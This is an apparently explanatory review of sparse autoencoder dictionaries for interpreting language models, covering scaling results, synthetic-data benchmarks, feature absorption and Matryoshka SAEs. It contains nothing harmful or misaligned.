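The prices in this example are invented. At $2 per GPU-hour, training the 26 dictionaries costs $624. If each probe costs $100 and each latent $20, the dictionaries become cheaper than probes at the eighth concept. Labelling all 1.9 million latents at a tenth of a cent each adds about $1,900 and moves the break-even point to the 32nd concept. If the dictionaries have latents for only 60% of the concepts the researcher wants, and the rest need probes as well, the break-even point moves to the 64th.

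This calculation assumes that a latent works as well as a probe. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which SAEs did poorly on practical tasks. Latents may do better than probes when there are very few examples. Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the examples they had used to find certain latents, subtracting the activations on texts without the concept from those on texts with it. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and in most cases they could not steer the model with them, even where the latents had worked. They limit this finding to cases with few examples.

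A dictionary may also lose its value when developers train the language model further. Mueller and colleagues warn that researchers may then have to find the directions again. McDougall and colleagues reduced this work for the chat versions of Google's Gemma models by taking the original models' dictionaries and training them further on the chat versions' replies to users.

A probe cannot find a concept that nobody has thought of, however large the budget. A dictionary may be worth its cost for finding such concepts, even if researchers rarely use it, but only if it contains those concepts.

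### What the search found in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues searched the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

Many of the latents were interpretable. One activates on both mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average.

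The dictionaries lacked latents for many concepts the model knew. To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote descriptions of these latents, and a person judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept. The model can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even in the largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

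This test could miss a latent that is only the sixth most active or has a poor description, so the true share may be higher. But the model has good knowledge of London, and such errors seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The researchers then asked which concepts get a latent. They chose 100 to 200 one-word names from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurs in text like the SAE's training data. Elements named often in that text almost always had a latent, while rarely named ones did not. In all three dictionaries, the chance that a concept had a latent reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those active at least once across 10 million tokens.

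| Latents | Dead | Live (arithmetic) | Frequency at which a concept has about an even chance of a latent (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | Once in 1 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

Some latents counted as dead may represent rare concepts. If a concept appears once in 12 million tokens on average, and its occurrences are independent, a latent for it has a 43% chance of staying inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

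Frequency matters at least partly because rare concepts contribute little to the loss, so training is less likely to create latents for them. Korznikov and colleagues found the same bias towards frequent concepts on artificial data. But the SAE's training text was very similar to Claude's, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency mattered in the SAE's text or in Claude's. Claude may also represent rare elements less distinctly because they seldom appeared in its training text.

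Some of the extra latents in larger dictionaries come from feature splitting. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary splits into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Other latents are new. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents that the researchers could not match to any nearby latents in the smallest.

A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. Someone searching the latents' labels for New York City would not find it.

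Templeton and colleagues infer that finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require about a billion live latents, and that the training data would have to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Computation grows with the number of latents times the number of tokens, so an 85-fold increase from 11.7 million live latents to a billion would require about 7,000 times as much computation, if the share of dead latents stayed the same.

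"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that its search of one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer concepts than the layer contains, although it gives no estimate of the total. The researchers expect that finding all the concepts in every layer with current methods would take much more computing than training the model did. They call this untenable and hope for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that take less computing to train or learn rare concepts from less data.

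### How the search scales on GPT-4

OpenAI's search of GPT-4 produced far fewer dead latents than Anthropic's largest dictionary had. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. About 7% of the latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in tests without countermeasures. To keep latents alive, the researchers started the encoder with the same directions as the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. The dictionary had about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's largest, which had twice as many latents in total.

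Gao and colleagues used TopK SAEs, so they could set the number of active latents, $k$, directly. They trained many dictionaries with different numbers of latents, $n$, and fitted a formula to the reconstruction error, measured as a share of the variance:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

With 32 active latents, doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by about 11%, and at 16 million latents the term is about 0.10. The second term is about 0.20 regardless of dictionary size. If the formula holds beyond the sizes tested, about a fifth of the variance will remain unexplained however large the dictionary is.

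Gao and colleagues were not sure at first that there should be such a floor. They suggest that the activations may contain noise, or structure that an SAE cannot represent. A larger dictionary alone would therefore not copy the activations perfectly, and the unexplained fifth is not a count of missing concepts.

Gao and colleagues also measured how many training tokens a dictionary needs before its error stops falling. For GPT-4, this number grows roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so a dictionary twice as large needs about 1.6 times as many tokens and 3.1 times as much computing. Templeton and colleagues expect faster growth, in proportion to $n$. Gao and colleagues point out that their own trend must break at some size, because each latent would eventually get almost no training signal. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach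 the same error.

To see how much the errors matter, they replaced GPT-4's activations with the largest dictionary's reconstructions. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The dictionary recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's performance on the more forgiving measure Bricken and colleagues used for their one-layer model, in which the baseline is a model with the activations removed.

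Gao and colleagues also report that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning. They add that their 64-token passages may be too short to show some of GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

### The Gemma Scope releases

The Claude and GPT-4 dictionaries each cover one layer of a model that outside researchers cannot run. Google DeepMind instead trained dictionaries for its open Gemma models and released them. The first set, Gemma Scope, took about 15% as much computing as training Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, according to Google DeepMind (2024). The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly a million times the size of English Wikipedia.

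Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 and covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters to produce it. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs in every layer on the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream. They also used Matryoshka training, a newer method that requires the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* overview, this helps SAEs detect more useful concepts.

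Gemma Scope 2 covers far more layers than the earlier searches but uses smaller dictionaries. The dictionaries available for every layer have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and those with a million exist only for the residual stream at four layers of each model. If the relation between concept frequency and dictionary size that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude also holds for Gemma 3, even the largest dictionaries will usually lack a latent for a concept that occurs much less than once in a million tokens. Researchers can therefore use the release to follow common concepts through a whole model, but the absence of a latent for a rare concept is not evidence that the model lacks that concept.

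Templeton and colleagues believe that large models often spread a concept over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer may capture only part of it. Gemma Scope 2 therefore includes crosscoders, which reconstruct several layers together, but they cover only four layers of each model. It also includes cross-layer transcoders, which learn to reproduce what the MLPs in all layers do, but only for the two smallest models. With a straightforward implementation, the computing needed for such dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues reduced this to roughly linear growth with specialised code, but training them still takes much more computing than training dictionaries for single layers.

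To save time, they tried building the multi-layer dictionaries out of single-layer ones. Many of the latents they picked from different layers represented roughly the same concept. They solved this by going through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, ruling out the most similar latents in later layers. The 1.9 million latents in the Gemma-2-2B example would probably include many such repeats and therefore represent far fewer distinct concepts.

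## Artificial activations whose true concepts are known

To check a whole dictionary, researchers need a full list of the true concepts, which they can get by making the activations themselves. They choose a set of directions to serve as the true concepts and decide how often and how strongly each one is present. To produce an activation, they add up the directions of the concepts present in it. They train the SAE on these sums alone, then compare its dictionary with the directions they chose.

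Artificial activations also suit the method better than a language model's do, because every concept in them is a direction and the researchers can give the SAE the right number of latents and the right L0.

### Good copies from the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 directions at random in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i c_i f_i$$

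Here $f_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, $c_i$ is its strength, which varies around 1, and $b_i$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. In one version of the data, every concept is present with probability 0.00625, so each activation contains 20 concepts on average. The other version has a long tail of rare concepts, as real activations seem to. The most common concept appears about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 300,000, but the average is still about 20 concepts per activation.

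The researchers trained four designs of SAE: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Each had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the truth. To measure recovery, they compared each true direction with the most similar direction in the dictionary:

$$r_i = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i \rVert \, \lVert d_j \rVert}$$

This cosine similarity is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The best match among 3,200 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.35, so a value above 0.8 is very unlikely to be luck.

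| | Equal frequencies | Long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | About 67% for BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | About 71% for all four designs |
| Concepts recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| Concepts recovered by the other three | Almost none (for BatchTopK, 3 of 3,200 above 0.8) | 7–9% |

Rarity can't explain the failures when the frequencies are equal. A more likely reason is that 3,200 directions are very crowded in 100 dimensions, so many different sets of 20 latents add up to nearly the same activation. A dictionary can then reconstruct activations fairly well without containing the true directions.

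Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit of 20 latents per activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This explanation is plausible but a little odd, because the true number of concepts varies between activations. BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can adapt to that variation, yet it did far worse.

When concept frequencies were long-tailed, all four designs recovered almost only the most frequent concepts. Matryoshka found a few more concepts of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones. A dictionary can miss many concepts and still cover most occurrences, because the most common 8% of concepts account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%.

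In the artificial data, rare concepts are as distinct as common ones when they appear, but the SAEs still missed them. An SAE alone can therefore produce a bias against rare concepts. This may help explain why the search of Claude 3 Sonnet found no latents for some rare chemical elements, although Claude may have added to the bias by representing those elements less distinctly.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Korznikov and colleagues reported that SAEs recover 9% of the true concepts. They have since revised the figure to 7–9% for three of the four designs, so the older figure does not describe SAEs in general.

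### What a wrong L0 does

Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, and researchers have mostly treated it as a free choice between sparser codes and more accurate reconstructions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested what happens when L0 is too high or too low.

Their smallest example has five concepts at right angles, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. The first concept tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. The researchers then set L0 to 1.8 and started the SAE from the correct directions. Training moved the SAE away from those directions, and the latents for the other four concepts each took on some of the first concept's direction.

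When the first concept instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the others' latents contained a negative amount of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". They suspect that such mixtures help explain why steering a model with latents often gives disappointing results.

In the "red square" example, the sparsity penalty favoured the wrong dictionary, but here the reconstruction error itself does, as their calculation with two concepts shows. Both concepts have strength 1 when present. The first appears alone in 40% of activations, giving (1, 0), and both appear in another 40%, giving (1, 1). The remaining 20% contain neither. The SAE can use only one latent at a time.

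1. With a separate latent for each concept, the SAE copies (1, 0) exactly. It can copy only one of the two concepts in (1, 1), for a squared error of 1. The average error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.
2. Suppose the first latent points along (0.6, 0.4) instead. The SAE then copies (1, 0) as (0.69, 0.46), with an error of 0.31, and (1, 1) as (1.15, 0.77), with an error of 0.08. The average error is about 0.15.

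The mixed latent represents neither concept but cuts the error by more than half. The same thing happened in a larger example with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. Researchers often compare designs by plotting error against L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that whenever L0 is too low, such a plot would lead researchers to reject the true dictionary.

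An L0 that is too high also produces mixed latents, but it seems less harmful than one that is too low. At an L0 of 18, many of the latents were still correct, while at 5 every latent was affected. An SAE whose L0 was gradually lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right directions, but one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error if some activations contain more concepts than the SAE is allowed to use. Their proof covers a simplified SAE without constant terms. It predicts some mixing even between concepts that occur together only by chance, but uncorrelated concepts did not mix in the five-concept experiment. The constant terms may explain the difference, since they can absorb a concept's average contribution.

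To find a suitable L0 for a real model, the researchers compared the directions of its latents. If many latents contain some of the same concept, their directions should be more similar. In the artificial data, the average similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. The researchers used this measure to estimate a suitable L0 of about 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, close to the level at which small groups of latents worked best as probes. Most of the open SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100.

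On some layers the measure hardly changes over a wide range of L0, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. There may also be no single right L0, since at 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

TopK is also sensitive to this choice. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment that Chen and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, with 128 true concepts and a stricter similarity threshold of 0.9. TopK recovered 98.4% of the concepts with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50. The near-perfect score that Korznikov and colleagues found for TopK may therefore have depended on using the right L0.

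Chen and colleagues' own method, Group Bias Adaptation, trains latents to activate at frequencies across a planned range. It recovered all 128 concepts when the range was right and five when it was wrong. Methods like these can work very well, but they may need facts about the concepts that nobody has for a language model.

### A larger test with related concepts

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data with more of the structure expected in language. The data has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present at a time. Of these concepts, 10,880 form family trees, in which a specific concept such as "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" and "animal" are too. Concepts with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", exclude each other. Concepts across the whole set are also weakly correlated.

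The researchers gave each SAE only 4,096 latents because they assume that a real dictionary always has fewer latents than the model has concepts. No dictionary could be complete, so the test was whether each latent matched a single concept.

They treated each latent as a detector for the concept with the most similar direction and computed its F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of the latent's activations that occur when the concept is present, with recall, the share of the concept's occurrences that the latent detects. A perfect detector scores 1. The best SAE design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88, while probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent concepts reached 0.974. The probes' score shows that the activations contain enough information to detect these concepts almost perfectly, so missing information does not explain the SAEs' lower scores.

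Explained variance was a poor guide to the quality of the latents here too. Matryoshka had the best latents but poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit, which picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, reconstructed the activations best, but its latents matched the true concepts poorly. When the researchers packed the concepts into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose but it recovered the true concepts less well. It was apparently using accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction.

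Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but did not test TopK. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and got a different ranking. With 100 active latents, TopK explained 95% of the variance, and the true directions had an average similarity of 0.83 to their nearest latents. Matryoshka came last, with 84% and 0.38. The two teams used different settings and measures of recovery, so it is still unclear which design recovers the true directions best.

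Researchers can also use artificial data to test the scores they use on real models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard set of such scores, partly by checking whether the scores agree with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data. Chanin used 35 of these SAEs (five designs at seven levels of L0) and a perfect dictionary built from the true directions. The study also measured how much each score changes when the same SAE is scored again, and whether the score can be used to distinguish different stages of training. Two scores, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of these checks, and Chanin advises against using them.

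### How far the results apply to language models

One objection is that a language model's concepts are not random, independent directions. Related concepts may have related directions, and some concepts may be circles or other curved shapes rather than directions. The experiments differ in how much of this structure they include.

| | Korznikov and colleagues | *Sparse but Wrong*, larger example | *SynthSAEBench* |
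|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 3,200 | 50 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 100 | 768 |
| Present on average | 20 | 11 | 34 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 50 | 4,096 |
| Average similarity of a concept to its nearest neighbour | About 0.36 (arithmetic) | 0 | About 0.15 |
| Relations between concepts | None | Random correlations | Family trees and weak correlations |

Korznikov and colleagues reply that more realistic data would only make the task harder, since three of the four designs fail even without correlations. That is not certain, because the concepts in their data are packed unusually close together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need a billion concepts to reach a nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.15, and the similarity in Korznikov and colleagues' data is more than twice as high. Real activations could be easier to search in this respect,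 even if correlations make the search harder.

The recovery rates of 7–9%, 43% and 99.9% are therefore weak evidence of how many concepts an SAE finds in a language model. The ranking of the designs is no stronger evidence of which one works best there. Korznikov and colleagues themselves call TopK's lead an artifact of the simplified setup, because on Gemma-2-2B the fully trained TopK SAE did not clearly beat versions with partly random weights.

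The finding that copying activations well does not guarantee recovering the true concepts holds up much better. One counterexample is enough to establish it, and the same result appeared in SynthSAEBench, where the concepts are less crowded and more structured. The bias towards frequent concepts should also carry over, because rare concepts add little to the error regardless of how their directions relate to those of other concepts.

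The effect of a low L0 does not depend on crowding either, because it appeared with concepts at right angles. It seems to require correlated concepts, but language surely has plenty of those. The estimate of 200 to 250 for Gemma-2-2B is less certain, because it relies on an indirect measure.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso go further and conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training, not the assumption that concepts are directions. Their data shows that SAEs fail even when this assumption is true, but not that it is true of language models, where both the SAEs and the assumption may be at fault. They acknowledge that they don't know how many concepts or how strong a correlation would match a real model, and that real models may have properties nobody has thought to include in the artificial data. An SAE design that recovered every artificial concept could therefore still fail on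 a language model.

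## First letters and board squares as known concepts

Researchers don't have a full list of a language model's concepts, but they know some of them in advance because certain tasks require them. A model that can name the first letter of a word must represent something about first letters, and a model that predicts legal chess moves must keep track of the pieces. Researchers can label such concepts automatically, train a dictionary without the labels, and use the labels to check what the dictionary contains.

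### The first-letter test

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on first letters. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, and ended with a word such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the activations at the final word and used them to train 26 probes, one for each letter. For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out clearly.

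None of the dictionaries matched the probes' F1 scores. With a low L0, the letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words that began with their letter. With a high L0, they caught most of those words but were also active on many that began with other letters. The average score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as the best settings, because the best L0 differs from letter to letter. Both ranges are also well below the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later estimated for layer 12 of the same model.

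The missed words followed a pattern. In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 is a fairly good detector of words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of that word, is active instead.

Latent 1085 contains some of the direction for S. Its cosine similarity with the S probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but on "short" it is about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is on words that start with S. It therefore adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction of "short" as latent 6510 usually adds for those words.

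To find out whether this matters to the model, the researchers turned off each latent in turn on "short" and measured the change in

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_y$ is the model's score for the correct letter and the sum runs over its scores for the other 25. Turning off latent 1085 had a far larger effect than turning off any other latent. The researchers then removed the S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, and the effect almost disappeared. The model was therefore relying on the part of the latent that stands for S, rather than on the rest of its meaning.

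Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. A general latent is inactive on some cases it should cover, and a more specific latent carries the general concept there. In harmless feature splitting, one latent covers words starting with a capital L and another covers words starting with a small one, so someone who finds both has the whole concept. With absorption, the exceptions look arbitrary, and a reader can't spot them from the texts that activate the general latent most strongly. Chanin and colleagues warn that relying on a latent to detect bias or deceptive behaviour is dangerous if it may have such exceptions.

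### Measuring absorption

The researchers turned the "short" example into a measure with the following steps.

1. Find the latents that together represent a letter. Start with the best one and add another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, so that latents for capital and small letters count together.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are inactive.
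3. On each such word, estimate the effect of turning off every active latent.
4. Count the word as a case of absorption if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and that latent's similarity with the probe is above 0.025.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

If the probe is right about 1,000 words that begin with S and the researchers find absorption in 50 of them, the absorption rate is 5%. The true rate is probably higher, because the measure leaves out words on which several latents share the general concept and words on which the letter latent is only weakly active. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. After that, the model has already copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so editing the activation at the word has little effect.

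Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and their own for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. The absorption rate rose with the number of latents and fell as L0 increased. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later reported a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK dictionary with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. On about half of the words that the probe classified correctly, more specific latents represented the first letter in place of the letter latents.

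Failing to find a latent for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly conclude that, for a single text, the information may be present even when its latent is inactive.

### Why training rewards absorption

Absorption occurs when one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". In a small example, the general concept, or parent, has the direction (1, 0). The specific concept, or child, has the direction (0, 1) and occurs only with the parent. The model's activation is then (1, 0) when the parent occurs alone and (1, 1) when both occur. The table compares two dictionaries, each with directions of length 1.

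| | Codes with the true dictionary, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Codes with the absorbing dictionary, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent only | (1, 0), one active latent | (1, 0), one active latent |
| Parent and child | (1, 1), two active latents | (0, 1.41), one active latent |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so the reconstruction term is the same for both. If the parent occurs in 25% of activations and the child in 5%, the true dictionary has an L0 of 0.30 and an average L1 penalty of 0.30. The absorbing dictionary has an L0 of 0.25 and an average L1 penalty of about 0.27, so training favours it.

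The absorbing dictionary needs an encoder that keeps the first latent inactive when the child is present. Subtracting the second neuron from the first does this, because the result is 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). The first latent's direction is still (1, 0). A test that only compares directions, like the ones on artificial data, would therefore count the parent as recovered even though the latent misses a fifth of the parent's occurrences.

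Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version. They let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and show that the copy stays exact throughout while the L1 penalty is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

Here $p_{11}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone. The penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so it pushes training toward more absorption at every step. The proof lets the child latent's direction grow longer, which most SAEs do not allow. With all directions fixed at length 1, the penalty when both are present is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. This still falls, from 2 to 1.41 instead of from 2 to 1, so the conclusion holds.

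The researchers confirmed this with a small SAE and four artificial concepts whose directions were at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When the researchers changed the data so that one concept occurred only with another, its parent, the SAE absorbed the parent and still learned the two unrelated concepts.

Absorption is often only partial when concepts vary in strength, as real ones do. With the child present and the parent's strength at 1.00, 0.90 and 0.75, the parent latent had activations of 0.22, 0.12 and 0. Without the child, its activation was 1.00. Absorption also occurs when the child doesn't always imply the parent. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent was still a third weaker when the child was present. Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK didn't prevent absorption either, because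 absorption still frees a latent that the SAE can use to copy something else.

Absorption leaves a mismatch between a latent's encoder and its decoder. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use such mismatches to work out which concepts imply which, though they add that a mismatch can have other causes.

### Board squares in chess and Othello

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger set of concepts than first letters, using two models of board games. One was the Othello model that Li and colleagues had trained. The other had the same design and learned chess from 16 million human games. Both learned from lists of moves alone. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time.

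The researchers trained over 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They listed every combination of piece and square as a separate property, such as a white knight on f3. This gave 768 properties for chess (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and 128 for Othello. Because the models represent pieces as "mine" and "yours", the researchers used only activations from just before White's move, where "mine" always means white.

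They scored each dictionary in two ways. Coverage measures how well single latents match single properties:

$$\mathrm{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(i, t; g)$$

For each property $g$ in the list $G$, the formula selects the latent $i$ that detects it best. A latent counts as active only when its activation is above some fraction $t$ of its highest activation. A score of 1 means that every property has a latent that detects it perfectly.

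Board reconstruction allows several latents to detect the same property. On 1,000 games, the researchers found all the latents that were right at least 95% of the time when used to detect a given property. On another 1,000 games, they marked the property as present whenever any of these latents was active, and computed the F1 score of the resulting board. The table gives the best scores for each method.

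| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A coverage of 0.48 is an average F1, not the share of properties the dictionary found. Many latents may be reliable but narrow. A latent that is active only when a knight on f3 is part of a common arrangement of pieces could be right every time and still detect only 30% of the knights on f3, for an F1 of 0.46. Several such latents can together detect most of the knights, which would explain why reconstruction is so much higher than coverage.

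The scores of 0.85 and 0.95 are good evidence that the dictionary keeps most of the information about the board, although the researchers needed labels to choose the latents. The coverage scores are disappointing for anyone hoping to read one concept from one latent. The shortfall does not come from the models, since linear probes can recover nearly all the information from them. Karvonen and colleagues did not test for absorption, so it is unclear how much of the gap it explains.

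The search also found concepts that are not tied to a square. One latent detects a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Another detects moves that block a diagonal check with a piece that is then pinned, so it can't move without exposing the king. Karvonen and colleagues also scored properties like these in chess, and coverage varied widely among them.

Dictionaries with 8,192 latents did better on both coverage and reconstruction than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes did not differ on the usual measures, L0 and the effect on the model's predictions. This is compatible with the finding that larger dictionaries absorb more. Both scores can rise while some general latents become less complete, because reconstruction can combine any number of narrow latents and coverage uses the best from a longer list.

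Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their list of properties reflects what people know about the games and may leave out concepts the models use. Board games may also differ too much from language for the scores to apply to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that latents for another Othello model were active far more often than those for language models. In its late MLP layers, the average number of active latents was close to 128, the dimension of the activation vector. SAEs rely on few concepts being present at a time, which may not be true of a crowded Othello board.

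### Matryoshka SAEs

Making a dictionary smaller reduces absorption but leaves out more of the specific concepts. Bussmann and colleagues wanted a dictionary with both general and specific latents, and named their design after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE has to copy the activation several times, first with a small group of latents at the front of the dictionary, then with larger groups that include the earlier ones:

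$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert h - \hat{h}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{h}_{1:m}$ is the copy that uses only the first $m$ latents, and $M$ is the list of group sizes. The main experiment used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. BatchTopK kept the codes sparse, and a further term prevented dead latents. The first latents must produce a good copy without the later ones, so they have to cover general concepts fully.

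In the parent and child example, suppose the first group contains only the parent latent and the second contains both latents. When both concepts are present, the absorbing dictionary's parent latent is inactive, so the first group reconstructs none of (1, 1) and has a squared error of 2. The true dictionary's parent latent reconstructs (1, 0), for an error of 1. Averaged over all activations, these errors add 0.10 to the absorbing dictionary's loss and 0.05 to the true dictionary's. With an L1 penalty weighted at 0.4, the total loss is about 0.21 for the absorbing dictionary and 0.17 for the true one. Without the nested term, the absorbing dictionary would have the lower loss, 0.11 compared with 0.12.

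Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial concepts arranged in a tree. It recovered them with little overlap, while an ordinary SAE absorbed parent concepts into their children. They then searched a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which now had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for both names and kept a general latent that covered them.

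The researchers compared Matryoshka with six other designs on Gemma-2-2B, training each on the same data in the same order. The table shows the comparison with BatchTopK at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for one letter, on average | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The method takes about 50% longer to train with five groups. The slightly worse copy is expected, because ordinary SAEs gain some of their accuracy from absorption. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about as well from the Matryoshka copies as from those of competing designs. When the researchers increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka's results stayed stable or improved on almost all measures, while those of other designs often got worse.

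The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is large, but it was measured on 26 very common concepts, which are likely to be near the front of the dictionary. The nested loss protects a parent from absorption only if the parent belongs to an earlier group than its child. If both belong to the last group, every copy that can use one can also use the other, so the loss favors absorption as much as before. Rare general concepts may therefore benefit much less than first letters do.

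### Can known concepts be changed separately?

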